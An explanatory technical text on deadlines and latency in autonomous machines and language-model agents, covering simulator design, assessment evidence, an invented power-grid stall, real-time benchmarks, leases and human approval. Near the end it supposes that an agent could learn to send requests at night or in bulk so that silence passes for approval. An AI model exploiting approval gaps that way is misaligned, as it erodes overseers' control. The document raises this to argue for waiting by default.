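Even a system that should never miss a deadline needs tests of what happens if it does. Lipari and Palopoli warn that a miss can expose a software bug that may crash the program or make its outputs inconsistent. They advise designers to keep the software in a consistent state after a miss and able to continue in a degraded mode. Testers should also combine delays with unfamiliar scenes, as Liu and Thapa Magar did.

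### Simulators that wait for the model

Many simulated robot tests hide the effects of latency. The simulator sends the model an image, then pauses the simulated world until it receives an action. Taking 10 s instead of 10 ms to choose each action therefore doesn't change the model's score. If the model hangs, the simulated world stays paused, so nothing can hit the robot.

As Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge, their simulator waited in this way for their safety filter. In their setup, the arm can move up to 5 cm per cycle in any one direction, and coming within 2 cm of a forbidden object counts as a collision. At full speed, the arm could travel 20 cm during the four extra cycles that the filter needed. The published collision rates therefore measure how well the filter chooses, but not how well it would protect an arm that keeps moving while the filter runs.

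Simulators that wait for the AI's next command are useful for comparing the quality of actions, because latency doesn't affect the result and testers can repeat a run exactly. To include latency, testers can record inference times on the robot's own computer, then let the simulation run for each recorded time while the robot continues with its old commands. With a 50 ms cycle and a recorded time of 220 ms, the new command takes effect in the fifth cycle after the image. Testers should keep the times in their original order, because shuffling them breaks up the clusters of late cycles that are most likely to violate a weakly hard constraint. Running the same scenes with and without the recorded delays shows how many failures are due to latency.

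To test how a hung model slows down the fallback on the same computer, the real computer has to control a simulated machine that moves in real time, because recorded times can't show this effect. The simulator must keep up, because if it slows down under load, the model has more time to respond than it would with a real machine.

### What an assessor should ask to see

For road vehicles, three standards give an assessor grounds to ask for evidence about timing. ISO 26262 deals with faults and recommends fault injection. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals with AI components, including those whose output is inadequate although nothing has broken. That fits a network that becomes too slow at a crowded crossing. UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products, calls for a safety case and for measurements in service that test its claims. None of them sets a maximum latency, so the assessor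 has to examine how the manufacturer arrived at its own limit:

| Evidence | What it should contain | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Derived budget | A calculation from speed, visibility and braking to a time limit for each stage and a number of permitted misses | The limit matches the software's usual running time |
| Worst-case evidence | The method used to bound each stage, and the longest times and runs of misses on the vehicle's own computer under full load | Only averages or percentiles |
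| False-alarm rate | Needless interventions per hour, and what that means for the whole fleet | The timeout was longer than in the stall tests |
| Fault-injection results | The time from each fault to the machine's physical response, for stalls at many different moments | The simulator waited for the model |
| Data-age logs | The age of the observation behind every executed action | The computer added the timestamps, not the camera |
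| Stoppage logs | Every stall and stop in service, with its place, length and cause | Only stops that needed outside help |

The timing budget should hold even when every stage is as slow as its limit allows. *Refining Timing Uncertainty from Logical Time Specification to Operation* sets the limits on execution time and jitter in an emergency-braking system so that every permitted combination keeps the worst-case reaction time at 30 ms. An assessor can repeat such a check by adding up the limits, and should be suspicious if the total fits the budget only with typical values.

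A latency budget also applies only to particular surroundings. Xu and colleagues describe SOTERIA, a framework that feeds latency limits into a digital twin, which is a simulated copy of the controller, the machine and its environment. If a company has tested its vehicles on wide suburban roads, the assessor should ask it to recalculate the budget before the vehicles drive in narrow streets, even if the software hasn't changed.

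A manufacturer must measure the false-alarm rate and the detection time with the same settings. Otherwise, it could demonstrate fast detection with a short timeout and few false alarms with a long one, even though no vehicle would have both.

Logs from vehicles in service can show that a safety proof no longer applies. If the proof assumes at most two missed deadlines in a row and a log contains three, the assumption was wrong, even if the misses were harmless because the vehicle was stopped at a red light. The manufacturer should then find the cause and recheck the safety case, rather than wait for three misses in a row to occur at speed.

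## Using language-model agents where time is short

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses an action, such as running a command or moving a robot, and reads the result before choosing the next one. Companies built most agents for work that can wait, such as writing software. When an agent switches power lines or steers a robot, a late answer can do harm. The safeguards developed for driverless cars only partly apply to these agents.

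### Why an agent's answer time has no firm limit

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the number of tokens varies between answers. *Held While Waiting* (2026) found that each extra token added about 19 ms to an agent's wait, while the length of the conversation so far had little effect. At that rate, a 100-token command takes about 2 s, and 2,000 tokens of reasoning add almost 40 s. Nobody can tell in advance how much reasoning a situation will trigger, and an attacker can increase the amount.

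Most tasks also require the model to respond several times in sequence. If an agent has to query a database, read a meter and look up a manual before it acts, each tool adds its own delay, and the model has to generate a new response after each result.

Many agents reach their model over the internet, through a provider that serves many customers and limits how much each can use per minute. An agent that uses up a minute's allowance in 20 s has to wait another 40 s. This is most likely to happen in an emergency, when the agent has most to do. If a request fails, the agent's program usually tries again after a pause. A program that gives up on each attempt after 30 s, makes up to four attempts, and pauses for 1, 2 and 4 s between them can spend 127 s failing to get a single answer, and more than ten minutes failing to get five in a row.

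An outage at the provider has no upper limit on its length. It also stalls every agent that depends on that provider at once, much as the San Francisco blackout left Waymo's cars waiting for the same few people. The agents' retries then add to the load on the service as it recovers.

### A change that stops halfway

In an invented example, a town has two power lines, North and South, each built to carry 10 MW. At 2:00 pm North is carrying 11 MW, and its protective relay will disconnect it after 30 minutes of overload. An agent decides to move a district that uses 3 MW from North to South. It has to open one switch and close another, and it expects the district to lose power for about ten seconds.

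| | Load on North | Load on South | District |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 11 MW | 5 MW | Has power |
| After the change | 8 MW | 8 MW | Has power |
| Halfway | 8 MW | 5 MW | No power |

At 2:01 the agent opens the first switch, and then its provider has an outage, leaving about 2,000 homes without power. If the agent had never started, the homes would still have power, and an operator would have had half an hour to make the change by hand.

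The control room gets no warning, because the overload alarm has just cleared and both lines look healthy. The agent's status page still shows "working" because its program is retrying. At 2:12, after residents phone in, an operator reconnects the district to North. At 2:15 the provider recovers, the model's answer arrives, and the agent closes the South switch as planned. The district now connects the two lines, so a short circuit on either could cut off both.

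A small program at the substation would have prevented all of this. The agent would send both steps together to the program, which would carry them out within a second or two and reverse the first if the second failed. A stall in the model could then no longer leave the change half finished. Pek and Althoff's car is safe for the same reason, because it never starts a motion without a stored way to end it.

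### Tests in which the world keeps moving

*System1-Arena* (2026) points out that most benchmarks for web agents, coding and customer support pause the environment while the model decides. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) describes the same practice in training, which means the model is not penalized for thinking too long.

In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) built three games that keep running while the agent decides what to do. The agent crosses a busy road, steers a snake towards apples that soon disappear, or cooks with a partner. If it has no answer when the game advances, the game applies a default action. The snake and the road-crosser keep moving in the same direction, and the cook stands still.

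The researchers measured time in tokens so that the results would not depend on server speed, and the game advanced one step for every 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. They ran each agent 32 times per setting and scored it from 0 to 1. A planning agent, which reasoned for as long as it liked, averaged 0.92 with the most time and 0.05 with the least. In one game, the snake kept moving while the agent was still reasoning about the snake's old position, and the finished plan steered it into a wall. A reactive agent always answered in time, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games got harder.

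The researchers' own design, AgileThinker, runs two models side by side. One plans without interruption. The other reads the latest game state and whatever the planner has written so far towards the end of each step, then picks an action. Its score fell only from 0.90 to 0.58 under time pressure, and from 0.88 to 0.50 as the games got harder. The design needs a planner whose unfinished reasoning other programs can read. The time pressure was mild by the standards of a moving machine, since 4,000 tokens take well over a minute at the speed measured in *Held While Waiting*.

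Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, tested much shorter times. They had language models trade Nvidia and Amazon shares in a simulation based on one day's prices, with $10,000 to start. The simulated exchange gave better prices to agents that answered sooner. The researchers sped the models up by storing their numbers with fewer bits, which makes the answers less accurate:

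| Model | Response time | Yield for the day |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, 16 bits | 1,302 ms | 17.2% |
| Same model, 8 bits | 801 ms | 23.1% |
| Same model, a fifth of its layers at 4 bits | 713 ms | 26.5% |
| Same model, two fifths at 4 bits | 623 ms | 12.9% |
| 7 billion parameters, 16 bits | 619 ms | −3.3% |
| Same model, 8 bits | 394 ms | −12.9% |

Speed helped only as long as the decisions stayed good. The smaller model lost more money at 394 ms than at 619 ms, and Kang and colleagues suggest that answering faster can mean losing money faster. In the fighting game *Street Fighter*, the best version of a 3-billion-parameter model answered in 200 ms and won 80% of its matches against the uncompressed original. A version that answered in 178 ms won only 12.5%. The game accepts about five actions a second, so answering in under 200 ms gave no advantage. The trading yields depend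 on the exchange's invented pricing rule and on a single trading day, so they are weak evidence about real profits, but performance peaked at a middle speed in both tests.

The newest models face the same trade-off on a longer timescale. For *Gym-Anything-RT*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) had coding agents build 100 small visual games, such as typing a code on a keyboard whose keys keep moving. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, set to reason at length, solved 9% of them at normal speed, 17% at a quarter of that speed, 57% at one sixty-fourth, and 75% when the game paused for each answer. With little reasoning, it solved 8% at normal speed and 58% when the game paused. One of the two researchers tried 20 of the games and solved nine.

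When GPT-6 Astra was allowed to write code, its success rate at normal speed rose to 31%. It wrote scripts that found the moving keys in the image and clicked them within 200 ms, while the model was still working on its next answer. This is a promising way to use a slow model, but on a real machine such a script would be unverified and would keep acting while the model stalled, so it needs its own time limit and watchdog.

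*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 50 games and web tasks, including winning an auction and booking cinema seats. The best success rate was 44%, and no model solved more than 36% of the tasks in all three attempts. Claude Opus 5 solved 70% of the tasks when the clock stopped while it answered, and 14% when the clock kept running. More reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 42% to 58% with the clock stopped, but lowered it from 16% to 8% with the clock running. That drop is only four tasks out of 50.

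Faster servers would solve at most part of the problem. When the researchers ignored server speed and counted every 64 tokens as one second, Claude Opus 5 solved 44% of tasks with little reasoning and 30% with more. Telling a model about the deadline is not enough either. In a board game with a ten-second limit per move, Gemini 3.8 Flash noted the limit, kept rechecking coordinates, and answered after 12.52 s.

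### Language models that control robots

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* reported a test in which language models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a 29-joint humanoid robot. The ten tasks included playing a toy piano, watering plants and loading a dishwasher. Each model practised every task five times, kept its notes and code, and then tried it in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. No model finished the laundry task.

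These success rates don't show how well the models handle delay, because the published scores don't indicate whether the simulation paused while a model answered or kept running. Even if it kept running, a slow model could still complete most of the tasks, because an abacus or a dirty dish stays where it is. The task closest to having a moving target involved a cart arriving on a conveyor, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded at it every time.

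When a model controls a real robot, time keeps passing while the model computes. The robotics company XDOF had GPT-6.2 Astra control two-armed robots in 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. It succeeded in 41.2% of attempts, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. It was the first model in that benchmark to unfold a T-shirt. In these tasks too, most objects stay still until the robot moves them.

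Factory work can leave little time for a language model to answer. 数智前线's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026), an article in the Chinese trade press, reports that GPT-6 Astra took 18.56 s to give a single answer. A loading station on a BMW production line has a 37 s cycle, long enough for only one such answer. In another trial, putting a pen in a pen holder took four hours and cost $55. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, also had to adjust for latency when running GPT-6 Astra on a real two-armed robot. But the model succeeded in 90% of attempts at a difficult object-selection task, compared with 30% for conventional control software, which is a good reason to involve it despite the latency.

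### A slow layer above a fast one

The usual approach is to let the slow language model choose goals while a faster program moves the robot. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a pretrained controller. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes a humanoid built this way, in which GPT-6 Astra directs a high-frequency walking controller.

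Some robot makers build both layers themselves. Figure's Helix, announced in 2025, uses a vision-language model to update the goal 7 to 9 times a second and a smaller network to turn it into movements 200 times a second, so each goal normally lasts for about 25 commands. If the upper layer stalled for five seconds, the lower one would send 1,000 commands based on the last goal it had received. NVIDIA's GR00T N1, from the same year, runs its upper layer about 10 times a second and its lower layer about 120 times a second.

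Those commands would appear normal because they arrive on time and are based on fresh images, so a watchdog on the motors would not trigger. The robot would keep its balance, but it would also keep reaching for a cup that someone has since taken away. The lower layer therefore must track the age of its goal and have a set response for when the goal is too old. For a humanoid, that response is usually to come to a stable stance and keep balancing.

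The time limit for an agent's answer depends on how far ahead the lower layer can work. *MotionBricks Is Now Something You Can Run* (Maier, 2026) describes an NVIDIA model that fills in a Unitree G1's motion between target poses, producing 0.6 to 1.9 s of motion per call. If the targets came from a model that needs 18.56 s per answer, the robot would run out of motion long before the next answer, so another program would have to supply targets in the meantime. A standing pose is a sensible default unless the robot is partway down a staircase.

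The lower layer must also be able to stop the robot on its own, because if a person steps in front of it, an instruction from the upper layer would come too late. The slow model can still improve the fast one between tasks. *The World Won't Wait* (2026) proposes this for games, using a slower model's reasoning to help a fast model make better decisions without pausing the game.

Alternatively, the slow model can check the fast one's proposals. 数智前线 reports that the success rate rose from 5.83% to 25.83% when GPT-6 Astra checked a VLA model's candidate actions. But if the robot waits for each check, it can act no faster than the slow model responds.

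### Deadlines and heartbeats

An agent's deadline, like a car's, comes from the physical situation. In the power example, the relay acts after 30 minutes. If an operator needs ten minutes to make the change by hand and two to notice that the agent has failed, the agent has to finish within 18 minutes.

Once the agent opens the first switch, however, the deadline becomes how long the district can go without power, which may be seconds if someone there depends on a medical device. A car's time budget also changes as it drives, but an agent can cut its own budget from minutes to seconds with one command. Designers therefore have to work out a deadline for every intermediate state. They can do this for a list of approved procedures, but not for an agent that invents its own.

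Cutting the model off at the deadline doesn't produce a usable answer. When Wen and colleagues stopped a reasoning model at its token limit, it usually took no action. It scored 0.01, compared with 0.39 for a model that doesn't reason at length. The answer at the deadline has to come from something else, such as a second, faster model or a fixed rule.

Heartbeats carry over less well to language-model agents. The agent's program can keep sending them while it waits for a model provider that has stopped responding, as in the power example. Counting the model's tokens as a heartbeat is better, but Gemini 3.8 Flash was still producing tokens the whole time it was over its ten-second limit. Voice assistants have a milder form of the problem. In *Never Stop Thinking* (2026), a fast component that starts talking while a slow one thinks cut the time to the first reply by about 67%, but that reply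 doesn't show that the slow component has finished.

A better heartbeat reports a completed step that another program can check, such as a switch that has moved. The timeout is hard to choose because healthy agents' response times vary so much. *SentinelBench* (2026) measured how quickly agents react to an event they were told to watch for. In one setting, GPT-5.4 had a median reaction time of 51.7 s and a mean of 81.4 s, so a timeout of 50 s would have rejected at least half of its successful reactions. It is often better to set an agent's timeout by how much time the situation allows and accept the false alarms, as long as a false alarm only hands the task to someone else.

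### Permissions that expire

In 1989 Cary Gray and David Cheriton described leases, permissions that lapse after a set time unless the holder renews them. Suppose the switches in the power example accept the agent's commands only under a 60-second lease. The provider fails at 2:01, the lease lapses by 2:02, and the operator can then take control knowing that no late command will interfere. When the agent tries to close the South switch at 2:15, the switch rejects the command.

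The switch itself has to make this check, because a command the agent's program sends after checking the lease could be delayed on the network and arrive after the lease has lapsed. Numbering the leases adds protection. If the agent held lease 7 and the operator now holds lease 8, the switch rejects any command marked 7, even if its clock is wrong.

A lease can also expire partway through a change. An agent that takes 65 s to answer would lose its permission between the two switches, and although the expired lease would block the late command, the district would stay dark. An agent should therefore start a change only if its lease lasts long enough to finish or undo it, and the end of the lease should trigger a local program that returns the equipment to a safe state. Network engineers have long had a tool like this. On Juniper's routers, an administrator can apply new settings on trial,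 and the router restores the old ones after ten minutes unless the administrator confirms the change. This protects against a change that cuts off the administrator's own connection, and it would work just as well for a stalled agent.

The agent's program must renew the lease only when the model makes progress. If the program renews it on a timer, the lease never lapses while the model hangs. Michael Barr described the same flaw in Toyota's watchdog.

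### Actions that can be repeated or undone

When an agent sends a command to a switch and gets no reply, the command may have been lost, or the switch may have moved and only the confirmation was lost. The agent can safely resend "open the switch", but resending "change the switch's position" could undo the first command. For a purchase or a trade, the agent can attach a unique number to the order so that the receiver executes it only once, however often it arrives.

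This protects against duplicates but not against staleness. Closing the South switch twice has the same effect as closing it once, but at 2:15 it should not have been closed at all. The agent has to check the current state before repeating any action, and again at the end. In one *Realtime-Bench* task, GPT-5.6 Sol closed bookings for two cancelled cruises, and an update then reopened bookings for one of them. The new screen reached the model six seconds later, but the model waited and then moved on without closing them again, so customers could still book a cancelled cruise.

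Settings and switch positions can be changed back, but a trader can resell shares only at the new price, and nobody can take back a sent email or restore a broken glass. Even a clean reversal may bring back a problem that has become more urgent. For example, reconnecting the district to North restores power but also brings back the overload. The instructions for undoing a change also have to be stored outside the model, because they are needed when the model stops responding.

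Designers can often make the intermediate state less harmful by changing the order of the steps. If the equipment allows the two lines to be joined briefly, the agent can connect the district to South before it disconnects it from North. A stall between the two steps then leaves everyone with power and gives the operator time to respond, whereas in the reverse order it would leave the district without power. The remaining risk is that a short circuit could cut off both lines while they are joined.

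### When the person who must approve does not reply

Many companies require a person to approve an agent's riskier actions. If nobody replies, whatever the system does next has consequences, even if it just keeps waiting.

The case for acting is strongest when the situation is getting worse. Suppose 2% of the agent's proposals are flawed, a reviewer would catch 80% of these, and a flawed action costs $1 million. Review is then worth $16,000 per proposal on average. In general, waiting pays as long as

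$$c\,t < p\,q\,W$$

where $c$ is the cost of each minute's delay, $t$ the wait in minutes, $p$ the chance that the proposal is flawed, $q$ the chance that the reviewer would notice, and $W$ the cost of a flawed action. If delay costs $1,000 a minute, the agent should wait no more than 16 minutes.

Reviewers may also help less than this assumes. In the web tasks of *Realtime-Bench*, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52.2% of the time and people 7.3%, apparently because people needed longer to understand unfamiliar rules. A reviewer who first sees a complicated proposal during an emergency has a similar problem. However, trained operators know their own network much better than these participants knew the tasks, and in the games people did much better than the best agent (72% compared with 31.7%).

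One reason for the agent to wait is that a reviewer's silence can be a sign that the proposal is flawed. Suppose reviewers answer 95% of sound proposals within five minutes but only half of the flawed ones, because something looks odd and they want to check. If 2% of all proposals are flawed, about 17% of those still unanswered after five minutes are. By the same formula, the agent should now wait more than two hours. A rule that treats silence as consent would let through the proposals that made a reviewer hesitate. If the reviewer is asleep and never saw the request, silence isn't evidence of a flaw, so the system should record whether anyone has opened the request.

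Treating silence as consent also weakens oversight over time. An agent trained to complete tasks could learn, without anyone designing it to, that requests sent at night or in large numbers tend to go through. If the harm is irreversible, average cost is a poor guide, because the company may not survive one bad outcome.

On balance, the agent should wait by default, except for particular actions that people have approved in advance. In the power example, the operators could agree that if nobody has replied after 15 minutes of overload, the substation's own program moves the district to South. They have tested that program, they can reverse its effect, and it needs no new judgement from the model. For an untested or irreversible action, the agent should alert a second person and keep waiting.

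The agent should ask for approval before the first step, never between steps, so that a slow reviewer can't leave a change half done. The approval also needs an expiry time. If the agent makes a plan at 2:00 and an operator approves it at 2:25, the loads may have changed, so the agent should measure them again before it operates a switch.
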